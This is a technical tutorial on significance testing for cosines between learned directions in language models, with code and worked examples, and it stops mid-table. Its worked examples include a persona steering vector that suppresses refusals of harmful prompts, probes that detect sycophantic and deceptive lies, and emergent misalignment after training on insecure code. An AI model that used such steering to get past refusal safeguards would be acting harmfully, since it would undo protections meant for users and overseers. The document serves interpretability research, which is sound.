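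With two learned vectors, there may be no unmarked images to use as a control, and the null may be plainly false from the start. For example, *Radioactive data* also compares the weight vector that a classifier learned from partly marked images with the one it learned for the same class from unmarked images. Even with half of the images marked, the cosine between the two was about 0.6. In 512 dimensions, that gives a Z-score of 13.6, which overwhelmingly rejects the isotropic null. But nobody would have expected two vectors trained to recognise the same class to be unrelated, so the rejection adds no new information.

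A steering vector and a probe's weights are usually in this second position. Both come from the activations of one network, often on similar texts, and nobody assigned either direction at random. A cosine with a Z-score of −10 shows that they are not independent, isotropic draws, but few researchers would have believed that they were. The cause could be shared examples, uneven activations or preprocessing, as the previous section described. Adding the steering vector could also suppress the behaviour that the probe detects, but the Z-score cannot distinguish this from the other explanations.

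## Building a Monte Carlo null for an observed negative cosine

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared a steering vector for a compliant persona with the refusal direction in two open chat models. At layer 20, the cosine was −0.180 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (4,096 dimensions) and −0.279 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (3,584 dimensions). As a control, they used a single random unit vector in each model. Its cosines with the persona vector, the refusal direction and a third learned direction were between −0.042 and 0.015.

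One random vector gives a rough idea of how small chance cosines are, but not of how much they vary or how rarely one would reach −0.180. Estimating these requires the null distribution, which takes a few lines of code to simulate.

These cosines are negative, as expected from how the researchers made the persona vector. They wrote eight system prompts instructing the model to answer everything in full and eight instructing it to withhold or evade, then subtracted the mean activations under the second set from those under the first. One prompt in the second set begins "Refuse to share any substantive information", and several others also include instructions to refuse. The subtraction should therefore leave a component that points away from refusal, provided the model represents instructed refusals somewhat like its refusals of harmful requests. This made the null hypothesis of no relation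 doubtful from the start, but the case is still a good example of how the test works.

### Drawing the random directions

The simulation keeps the refusal direction fixed and replaces the persona vector with B random vectors. Each consists of d independent standard normal numbers divided by the vector's length, which makes every direction equally likely. The dot product with the unit refusal direction is then one draw from the null distribution. In Python:

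```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
d, B, c_obs = 4096, 10_000, -0.180
r = refusal / np.linalg.norm(refusal)        # the fixed direction

G = rng.standard_normal((B, d))              # B random vectors
c = (G @ r) / np.linalg.norm(G, axis=1)      # B random cosines

z = (c_obs - c.mean()) / c.std(ddof=1)
p_one = (1 + np.sum(c <= c_obs)) / (B + 1)
p_two = (1 + np.sum(np.abs(c) >= abs(c_obs))) / (B + 1)
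```

The mean of the 10,000 cosines should be within about 0.0003 of zero, and their standard deviation should be close to 1/64, or 0.0156. The most negative will typically be around −0.06, so none will come near the observed −0.180, which has a Z-score of about −11.5. For Qwen, with d = 3,584 and an observed cosine of −0.279, the Z-score is about −16.7.

A common mistake is to draw the entries uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of from a normal distribution. All the entries are then positive, so the vectors point in similar directions, and any two of them have a cosine near 0.75. Drawing between −1 and 1 is a subtler mistake. It favours directions towards the corners of a cube, which hardly matters if the fixed direction has many entries of similar size. But if the fixed direction lies along a single coordinate axis, no draw can have a Z-score much beyond 1.7. Cai and colleagues tested both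 kinds of data for uneven directions, using the smallest angle among a set of vectors. In five dimensions, the test gave a positive result in 90.5% of 2,000 simulations for entries between 0 and 1, but in only 7.45% for entries between −1 and 1, compared with 4.3% for normal data.

### The simulated p-value and its floor

Let b be the number of simulated cosines at least as extreme as the observed one. The obvious estimate of the p-value is b/B, which here is zero. A p-value of zero would mean that the result was impossible under the null, and no finite simulation can establish that. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend

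p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The formula follows from ranking the cosines by how extreme they are. If the null is true, the observed cosine is one more draw from the same distribution as the B simulated ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. The chance that b or fewer of the simulated values are at least as extreme as the observed one is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that you get the same number by adding the observed case to the random ones and taking the proportion of values at least as extreme as the observed one.

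Using b/B instead produces too many false alarms. Phipson and Smyth show that a test at level α then rejects a true null with probability (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 100 draws and a nominal level of 1%, the actual false alarm rate is 2/101, or almost 2%.

The smallest p-value that a simulation with B random draws can give is 1/(B + 1). With one random vector as the control, that minimum is one half. With 10,000 draws it is about 0.0001, and the Llama and Qwen cosines both receive this value, although the exact one-sided probabilities are about 2 × 10⁻³¹ for Llama and 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ for Qwen. It would take roughly 6 × 10³⁰ random directions to find one whose cosine with the refusal direction is as negative as that of Llama's persona vector.

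The code computes one-sided and two-sided p-values. The one-sided p-value counts only cosines at or below −0.180 and suits a researcher who predicted the sign. The two-sided p-value also counts cosines of 0.180 or more. Choosing the tail after seeing the sign raises the false-alarm rate from the nominal 5% to 10%.

The Z-score has no such floor, because it uses only the mean and standard deviation of the draws. It does have a sampling error, which for a normal null is approximately

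standard error of Z ≈ √((1 + Z²/2) / B)

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the null's mean, and the Z²/2 comes from uncertainty about its standard deviation. When the Z-score is large, uncertainty about the standard deviation causes nearly all of the error.

| Random directions B | Smallest possible p-value | Standard error of Z when Z = −11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no estimate possible |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.82 |
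| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |

A thousand draws are enough to distinguish a Z-score of −11.5 from one of −10, but converting such a Z-score into a probability requires knowing the shape of the distribution far beyond the most extreme draw. For Qwen's cosine, the normal curve gives a probability about 300 times too large. The exact distribution gives the correct probability for the isotropic null, but when a null is known only from simulation, any p-value below the floor set by the number of draws is an extrapolation.

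For the isotropic null, the simulation only serves to check the code, since Z = c√d and the exact law already give the answer. If the simulation and the formulas disagree by more than the sampling error, there is a bug. Simulation is necessary for nulls without a convenient formula, such as random directions that follow the uneven spread of real activations, or directions rebuilt from relabelled data.

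### Standard deviation and standard error

The Z-score divides by the standard deviation of the random cosines, which measures how far a single random cosine typically falls from their mean. This is easily confused with the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by √B. The standard error measures how precisely the simulation estimates the mean of the null distribution, and it shrinks towards zero as B grows.

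Dividing by the standard error of the mean inflates Z by a factor of √B. With 10,000 draws, Llama's Z-score of −11.5 would become −1,152. The control vector's cosine of 0.012 with the persona vector, which is 0.8 standard deviations from zero, would get a Z-score of 77. Large errors of this kind are easy to detect because a Z-score in 4,096 dimensions cannot exceed 64 in magnitude.

The wrong formula appears beside the right answer in Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-70B to predict attributes of chemical elements, such as atomic number and group in the periodic table, and tracked the cosines between the probes' weight vectors across 80 layers. To show which cosines were larger than chance, they shaded the range that should contain 99.9% of random pairs. Their appendix gives this range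 as

μ ± zσ/√n

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled cosines, n is the number of pairs and z is 3.29. The reported limits are ±0.0364.

The model has 8,192 dimensions (printed as 8,129 in the paper), so σ is 1/√8,192, or 0.0110, and 3.29σ is 0.036. The reported limits therefore match μ ± zσ, without the √n, so the shaded band is correct despite the error in the printed formula. With 10,000 pairs, for example, the printed formula would have given limits of ±0.00036, and about 97% of random pairs would have fallen outside a band meant to contain nearly all of them.

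### From a Z-score back to an angle

Zhong and Li describe the persona vector as "approximately orthogonal" to the refusal direction in the main text and "anti-correlated" with it in the appendix, based on the same two cosines. Both descriptions are defensible, because the angles of 100 and 106 degrees are fairly close to a right angle, but random directions would almost never deviate from it that much.

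To recover the strength of an alignment from a Z-score, divide by √d:

c = Z / √d

The squared cosine, c², is the share of v's squared length that lies along the boundary normal. The component of v along the normal has length ‖v‖|c|, and by Pythagoras its squared length and that of the perpendicular component add up to ‖v‖². The share c² equals Z²/d. In the table, the cosine is fixed in the second and third columns, and the Z-score is fixed in the last two.

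| Dimensions d | Z-score for a cosine of −0.1 | Share of squared length | Cosine for a Z-score of −6.4 | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | −2.8 | 1% | −0.231 | 5.3% |
| 4,096 | −6.4 | 1% | −0.100 | 1.0% |
| 8,192 | −9.1 | 1% | −0.071 | 0.5% |

A Z-score measures how surprising a cosine would be if the direction were random. It does not measure how strongly the two directions oppose each other, and Z-scores from models of different widths are not comparable. At any width, a step along a direction with cosine −0.1 changes a linear probe's score by a tenth as much as an equally long step along the normal. A paper that reports only a Z-score should at least give the width, so that readers can work out the cosine.

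The refusal direction accounts for 3.2% of the persona vector's squared length in Llama and 7.8% in Qwen. A long enough step along a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.180 can still cancel any given amount of refusal, so it does not quite follow from the small cosines that the persona cannot suppress refusal by direct cancellation, as Zhong and Li conclude.

They also added the persona vector at layer 20, which lowered the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. The effect has the sign that the cosine suggests, but its size does not follow the Z-score, since Qwen has the more extreme Z-score and the smaller drop. This compares only two models, and the researchers matched step lengths within each model but not between them. Not every lost refusal became compliance. In Llama, 42.2% of the steered responses did not refuse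 and had content that the judges rated harmful, while 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic.

Zhong and Li's removal experiments give better evidence that the persona direction matters, and this evidence doesn't depend on the cosine. After adding the direction to Llama's activations at layer 20, they projected it out at layer 22, and the refusal rate recovered to 85.9%. Projecting out a random direction at layer 22 left the rate at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but removing it immediately after adding it mostly just undoes the addition.

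### A null for a trend across widths

Random directions are more nearly perpendicular in wider models, so a quantity based on projections can shrink with width for purely geometric reasons. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, had to rule this out. They looked for the direction in a model's final activations that stands for how common each token is. To find it, they fitted a vector whose token scores, after the model's last linear map, best matched the logarithms of the tokens' frequencies in a large body of text. For each prediction they then computed

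λ = (projection of the final activation onto that direction) / β

where β is the length of the fitted vector. A λ of 1 means that the prediction includes the token frequencies at full strength, and a λ of 0 means that it does not include them at all.

Well into a passage of text, the absolute value of the average λ was 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.059 in Llama 3.1 70B. Across the base models of three families, it fell roughly as the width to the power −2.01 ± 0.22. To build the null, Liu and colleagues replaced each model's fitted direction with 200 random unit vectors and kept the activations, β and the passages the same. The exponent for the random directions was −0.79 ± 0.04, so geometry alone does not explain the steeper decline for the fitted directions.

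The typical size of a random cosine falls as d to the power −0.5, but the simulated exponent for random directions is −0.79 because the statistic is a scaled projection, not a cosine. For a random direction, it equals the absolute cosine multiplied by the length of the average activation and divided by β. The ratio of that length to β also varies between models and must account for the remaining −0.29. Comparing the real exponent with −0.5 would therefore have overstated the difference. The simulation gave the right baseline because it used each model's own activations.

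Two details weaken the result a little. First, Llama 3.1 70B has a negative λ, and the absolute value of a quantity that passes through zero can look arbitrarily small on a logarithmic scale, which can steepen the fitted line. Second, in the 405-billion-parameter model, the real value is close to the random ones. The error bars on the random points don't show whether it differs from them, because they give the standard error over 200 directions, which is 14 times smaller than the standard deviation. A better test would count how many of the 200 random directions gave a λ at least as large.

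### Searching over layers and candidates

All the p-values so far assume a single cosine chosen in advance. Researchers often compute a cosine at every layer, or for many candidate directions, and report the most extreme one. To interpret it, they need to know how extreme the most extreme cosine in such a set would be by chance.

By Ball's bound, a random direction has a cosine of −t or lower with probability at most e^(−dt²/2). Among m random directions, the expected number that extreme is at most m e^(−dt²/2), which falls to 1 when

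t = √(2 ln m / d)

The most negative of m random cosines typically lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations below zero. That is 2.6 for the 33 sets of activations that Zhong and Li extracted from Llama (one before the first layer and one after each of the 32 layers), 3.7 for a thousand candidates and 5.3 for a million. The formula tends to overestimate, and the typical value for a thousand random cosines is about 3.2. If cosines of either sign count, m doubles.

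Llama's Z-score of −11.5 would remain significant after correcting for a search over any realistic number of ready-made candidates. Zhong and Li also fixed layer 20 as the steering layer, and the cosine is negative at every layer they list in both models, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of layer. The correction cannot account for a direction that someone has optimised to oppose the refusal direction, because gradient descent can reach a cosine of −1 and there is no useful way to define how many candidates it has in effect searched.

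When several cosines matter, not only the most extreme, the standard remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/m, where m is the number of tests. The Holm correction is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant.

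Holm's method keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below α. Suppose m₀ of the m nulls are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has rejected at most m − m₀ false nulls, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires one of the m₀ true nulls to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, and the chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. The argument holds even if the tests depend on each other, as they do for neighbouring layers.

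### Eleven concepts and one reward direction

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a test of this kind on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. They fitted a single direction in its 4,096-dimensional activation space to the preferences of 941 people in the Community Alignment dataset. To find out what this direction rewards, they measured its cosine with each of 11 concept directions. They built each concept direction from pairs of responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written to differ in one quality, such as confidence or formatting. Seven of the 11 cosines were significant at the 5% level when tested against 10,000 random directions. They mention no correction for multiple tests.

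The exact law gives the p-values for their cosines directly. The last column holds the threshold from Holm's method at α = 0.05.

| Concept | Cosine | Z-score | Two-sided p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.0766 | 4.9 | 0.0000009 | 0.0045 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0648 | 4.1 | 0.00003 | 0.0050 |
| Fluency | 0.0616 | 3.9 | 0.00008 | 0.0056 |
| Diversity | 0.0595 | 3.8 | 0.00014 | 0.0063 |
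| Formatting | 0.0530 | 3.4 | 0.0007 | 0.0071 |
| Repetition | −0.0411 | −2.6 | 0.0085 | 0.0083 |
| Factuality | 0.0353 | 2.3 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0315 | −2.0 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| Safety | 0.0297 | 1.9 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Values | 0.0295 | 1.9 | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| Creativity | −0.0219 | −1.4 | 0.16 | 0.050 |

Five concepts pass the test. Repetition misses the threshold by 0.0002, and factuality fails as a result. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, a p-value of 0.0085 has a standard error of 0.0009, so repetition could have passed or failed by chance. Calculating the p-value from the exact null distribution removes that uncertainty.

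The cosine for sycophancy is beyond the isotropic 5% limit of 1.96/64, or 0.0306, yet Eldagla and colleagues count it as not significant. Noise in 10,000 draws would not usually produce a gap this large, so their scoring, which also involved five random seeds, probably differed in some detail. This discrepancy makes no difference after the correction.

The number of draws limits which results can remain significant after correction for multiple tests. With 11 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/11, which requires at least 219 random directions. With 200, no concept could pass, however large its cosine. Testing 16,384 candidate directions, the number of features in the dictionary that Eldagla and colleagues trained on the same model's activations, would require more than 327,000 draws or the exact formula. The shortcut b/B can produce many false positives here. Phipson and Smyth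 give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random permutations. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have an estimated p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction.

Holm's method is also stricter than necessary, because the concepts overlap. The directions for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so testing both is practically one test. A simulation can account for this overlap by repeatedly drawing a random population direction, computing its cosines with all 11 concept directions, and recording the largest absolute value. Comparing the absolute value of each observed cosine with these maxima corrects for testing 11 concepts without treating near-duplicates as separate tests. The repetition concept might pass under this correction.

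Selection also affects steering results. Liu and colleagues multiplied the token-frequency component of the activations by various factors in nine models and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems. At the best factor for each model, accuracy improved significantly in two models, Gemma-3-12B (p = 0.0034) and Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.011). After Holm's correction across the nine models, only Gemma's improvement remains significant, because Llama's p-value exceeds the second threshold of 0.05/8, or about 0.006. This correction does not account for choosing the best factor in each model, and Liu and colleagues call the p-values optimistic.

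No correction of this kind accounts for uncertainty in the directions. When Eldagla and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write the contrasting texts for six of the concepts from identical prompts, the new concept directions had an average cosine of only 0.667 with the old ones. For repetition the cosine was −0.248, so the sign of its alignment with the population direction depends on which model wrote the examples. Diversity, with a Z-score of 3.8, fell below the significance threshold with the second set of texts. The population direction is uncertain too. When the researchers fitted it separately to two halves of the users, the two versions had a cosine of 0.372, though their scores for responses had a correlation of 0.92.

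Two directions can differ substantially in angle and still produce similar scores, so a test against the isotropic null can fail to detect a relation between them. On PRISM, a second preference dataset, the fitted population direction had a cosine of 0.0118 with the reward model's original scoring direction. That is a Z-score of 0.76, typical of a random direction, but the scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.63.

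## When activations occupy few of their dimensions

If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the scores from two directions would equal the cosine of the angle between them, apart from sampling error. Real activations vary strongly along a few directions and hardly at all along most, and directions learned from them lie mostly along those same few. Two unrelated learned directions can therefore have a cosine that would be almost impossible under the isotropic null.

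### How many dimensions the activations use

The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations spread around their mean. Along a unit vector u, their variance is uᵀΣu. The eigenvectors of Σ, also called principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along them. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, tr Σ, which is the total variance. The participation ratio turns them into a count of dimensions:

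PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes this quantity as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. It equals d when every direction has the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all the variance.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured it in the final layer of six models reading Wikipedia text.

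| Model | Width d | Participation ratio | Directions that hold 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |

The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the largest ones dominate it. For Qwen2.5-7B it is only 19, although it takes 723 directions to capture 90% of the variance. The ratio also changes with depth. At a middle layer of the same model it is 1.02, and one direction holds 99% of the variance.

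Other measurements point the same way. In six language models with widths around 5,000, *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance. Guda removed the directions that varied most between prompts, and the participation ratio of the remainder was still only 28 to 64 across eighteen models on one set of prompts. (A small sample can understate the ratio, which cannot exceed the number of activations minus one.)

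Researchers have known for years that the isotropic null fits these models badly. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compared the average cosine between representations in several kinds of transformer with the 95th percentile for isotropic draws and concluded that isotropic data would be very unlikely to produce such averages.

### A null with the data's covariance

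A learned direction can reflect the activations' covariance Σ even when the labels are meaningless. Suppose a researcher labels activations by coin flips and subtracts one group's mean from the other's. With n₁ and n₂ activations in the groups, the difference has mean zero and covariance (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)Σ, and it is approximately normal for large groups. It is therefore far more likely to point along a principal component with a large eigenvalue than along one with a small eigenvalue.

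This suggests replacing the isotropic null with a covariance-matched null, in which v is a normal vector with mean zero and covariance Σ. Let w be a fixed boundary normal of length 1. The dot product w·v has mean zero and variance wᵀΣw, and the squared length of v averages tr Σ. If that squared length varies little from draw to draw, dividing one by the other gives

variance of cos(v, w) ≈ wᵀΣw / tr Σ

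When all the eigenvalues are equal, this is the familiar 1/d. Otherwise it depends on where w points.

If w is also a draw with covariance Σ, independent of v, then wᵀΣw averages tr(Σ²) before we scale w to length 1, and the squared length of w averages tr Σ. The variance becomes

variance of cos(v, w) ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1 / d_eff

where d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) is the effective dimension, the same quantity as the participation ratio. Ma and Li (2026), in *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives*, derive this result for a problem in quantum computing, but the mathematics is general. They also give a version for two vectors with different covariances:

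variance of cos(v, w) ≈ tr(Σ_v Σ_w) / (tr Σ_v × tr Σ_w)

Setting Σ_w = wwᵀ recovers the formula for a fixed normal. If either vector is isotropic, the result is 1/d, however unevenly the other is distributed.

The approximation requires an effective dimension well above 1. The squared length of v has a relative standard deviation of √(2/d_eff), which is 20% at an effective dimension of 50. When the effective dimension is close to 1, as in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, nearly every draw lies along the same line, so the cosines between independent draws are mostly near −1 or 1.

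Under the isotropic null, a cosine of −0.2 in 4,096 dimensions has a Z-score of −0.2 × √4,096 = −12.8, and the probability of a cosine that negative is about 10⁻³⁸. If both vectors are draws from data with an effective dimension of 50, the cosine's standard deviation is 1/√50, or 0.14, and the Z-score is −0.2 × √50 = −1.4. In 50 equally varying dimensions, about 8% of random directions would have a cosine of −0.2 or lower.

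The effective dimension alone does not determine the Z-score for a particular boundary normal. Suppose 32 principal components share 80% of the variance equally, while the other 4,064 share the remaining 20%. The effective dimension is again 50. The table shows how the Z-score of the same cosine depends on how much of the normal's squared length lies in the 32 strong directions.

| Share of the normal in the 32 strong directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Z-score of −0.2 |
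|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.158 | −1.3 |
| 80% (typical of a draw from the data) | 0.141 | −1.4 |
| 10% | 0.050 | −4.0 |
| 0.8% (typical of an isotropic direction) | 0.016 | −12.8 |
| 0% | 0.007 | −28.5 |

Uneven variance can also make a cosine more surprising. If the probe relies only on directions in which the activations barely vary, the covariance-matched null is narrower than the isotropic one. A researcher who has the probe's weights should therefore compute wᵀΣw / tr Σ and use the effective dimension only as a rough guide.

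The correction can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Zhong and Li's cosine of −0.279 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an isotropic Z-score of −16.7. With Quemy's effective dimension of 19, the Z-score would be −1.2. This is only an illustration, because Quemy measured the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B on Wikipedia text, whereas Zhong and Li compared directions at layer 20. The covariance should come from the same layer, token position and kind of text as the direction. For a vector built from paired contrasts, it should be the covariance of the differences within pairs.

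### Simulating the null

Random mixtures of the centred activations have the right covariance automatically, so the simulation never needs to build a d × d matrix:

```python
Xc = X - X.mean(axis=0)                  # n activations, mean removed
G = rng.standard_normal((B, len(Xc)))    # random weights for each activation
V = G @ Xc                               # B directions, covariance as in the data
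c = (V @ w) / (np.linalg.norm(V, axis=1) * np.linalg.norm(w))
```

Each row of V is a randomly weighted sum of all the centred activations. The rest of the calculation is the same as for isotropic draws.

The sample covariance is a poor estimate when n is not much larger than d. With fewer activations than dimensions, every simulated direction lies in the subspace that the sample spans. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, handles small samples with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces the sample covariance with a weighted average of itself and an isotropic matrix of the same trace. The simulated vectors can then lie outside the sample's subspace, but they are also more isotropic than the data. Quigley recommends comparing the participation ratio of the simulated vectors with that of the real ones. In one of the tests, which scaled all vectors to unit length,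 the participation ratio of the null for Word2Vec embeddings differed from the real one by 13 standard deviations.

Comparing embeddings with random vectors that have the same covariance can still reveal structure that the covariance doesn't explain. Quigley estimated the local dimension, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a word, on samples of 2,000 words from two sets of 300-dimensional embeddings. The estimate was 26 to 27 for the real embeddings and 61 to 71 for the random vectors. But a measure that other researchers had used as evidence of tree-like structure was within two standard deviations of its mean for the random vectors, so the covariance alone could account for it.

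The covariance-matched null is weighted towards high-variance directions because noise in the data is too, but those directions may have little effect on the model's output. Quemy added perturbations of equal length to GPT-2 small's final-layer activations and measured how far the predicted distribution over next tokens moved. Eight random directions moved it by 0.56 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information), and the eight directions with the most variance moved it by 0.12. The eight directions ranked most influential by a calculation from the output layer moved it by 6.0. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses a stricter variant of the covariance-matched null that draws only from the top eight principal components, which the next section covers.

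### What a shared mean does

Activations often share a large mean, which moves the centre of the null distribution away from zero. Write each activation as μ + x, where μ is the mean and x has mean zero and covariance Σ. For two independent activations, the dot product averages ‖μ‖² and each squared length averages ‖μ‖² + tr Σ, so their typical cosine is

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

If the mean and the spread both grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, this ratio stays the same at any width. Lopez Fune (2026) demonstrates this in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* with synthetic vectors of 2 to 10,000 independent entries. When the entries came from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, the average cosine settled at a clearly positive value, which is 0.75 according to the formula. Centring each coordinate and scaling it to unit variance brought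 the average to zero for every distribution tested.

Averaging makes the bias stronger. The mean of n activations keeps all of μ but only 1/n of the variance. If ‖μ‖² equals tr Σ, two single activations typically have a cosine of 0.5, while two averages, each over 100 activations, have a cosine of 0.99, even if the activations come from unrelated texts.

Against a fixed unit normal w, the null for a single activation is centred at approximately

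w·μ / √(‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

which may be negative. Suppose the mean has a cosine of −0.2 with w and again ‖μ‖² equals tr Σ. The centre of the null is then −0.14. With the covariance from the 80% row of the table, its standard deviation is 0.10, so an observed cosine of −0.2 has a Z-score of only −0.6.

A difference of class means avoids this problem because both means contain μ, which the subtraction cancels. Centring all the activations beforehand changes neither that difference nor the weights of a probe trained without a penalty on the offset b. Centring matters when someone uses an average activation as a direction without subtracting a baseline, but it does not change Σ. Lopez Fune's standardized vectors became isotropic because their entries were independent. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, and scaling each one separately does not remove the correlations.

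### Truthfulness probes that agree at right angles

Uneven variance can also hide a relation between two directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise false statements in several domains and asked why only some of the probes worked in other domains.

Their main dataset covers five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each of the first four has about 1,200 statements, half true and half false, which the researchers generated with Gemini 3 Pro and filtered by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing benchmark. They added a set of sycophantic lies, in which a model abandoned its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In another set, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true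 statements went against what the user expected. They also included three existing tests of deception.

The main experiments used logistic regression probes trained on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with activations averaged over the tokens of each response. Transfer was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another, but mostly scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on all domains together worked well in all of them.

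The ordinary cosine between probes explained these results poorly because it was near zero for most pairs, including pairs with very different transfer. The definitional probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, while the sycophancy probe reached 0.60 on definitional ones. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimension below 100 (below 200 according to an appendix), so most of a probe's weight vector can lie in directions where the activations barely vary. Those components barely affect the probe's scores but count fully in the cosine.

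Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by the variance of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weight vectors of two probes. The covariance between the scores a·h and b·h is aᵀΣb, and their variances are aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. When the activations have equal variance in every direction, it reduces to the ordinary cosine.

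The two measures can differ widely even in two dimensions. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and the two probes are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which looks like strong opposition. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09) = 0.998, so the probes give almost identical scores.

Across pairs of training and test domains, a linear fit predicted AUROC from the Mahalanobis cosine with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The squared rank correlations were 0.95 and 0.75, respectively. In simulations with five kinds of synthetic data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

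Ying and colleagues leave the explanation for this tight fit to future work, but part of it follows from the definition. Let δ be the difference between the class means in the test domain. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard alternative to logistic regression, gives the test domain's own probe as b = Σ⁻¹δ, up to scale. Then aᵀΣb = a·δ, and

cos_Σ(a, b) = [a·δ / √(aᵀΣa)] / √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The bracketed term is the gap between the two classes on probe a's score, in standard deviations, and AUROC rises with that gap. The denominator depends only on the test domain, so the Mahalanobis cosine is nearly a direct measurement of transfer. But computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, and those labels are enough to measure transfer itself.

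The Mahalanobis cosine is suited to comparing two probes, since both score activations. A steering vector v is added to an activation, which changes the score of a probe w by w·v regardless of the covariance Σ. Dividing this change by √(wᵀΣw), the standard deviation of the probe's score over the data, shows how large it is relative to the score's normal variation.

In one experiment, truth directions specific to one domain steered a model better than a direction common to all domains. Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and projected out its direction to separate the two kinds. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both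 effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only 1.05.

### A baseline that every text direction beats

The same problem arises in a model's parameter space, where the isotropic null is even narrower. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In one test, Nadaf checked whether the first training step on insecure code already moves Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards such answers.

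For each of 195 test items, Nadaf paired a misaligned answer with an aligned answer to the same question, and neither concerned the training data. The margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, and its gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Adam, the standard optimiser, begins by moving every parameter up or down by the same amount, so the first training step is a vector of plus and minus signs. A positive cosine between this vector and the margin's gradient means the step shifts the model towards the misaligned answer.

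For about 10¹⁰ trained parameters, the isotropic null predicts that the cosine has a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁵. A random sign vector agreed with this prediction, with cosines that had a mean of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ and a standard deviation of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ across the test items. The last column of the table divides each mean cosine by that standard deviation.

| Direction in parameter space | Mean cosine with the margin's gradient | In random standard deviations |
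|---|---|---|
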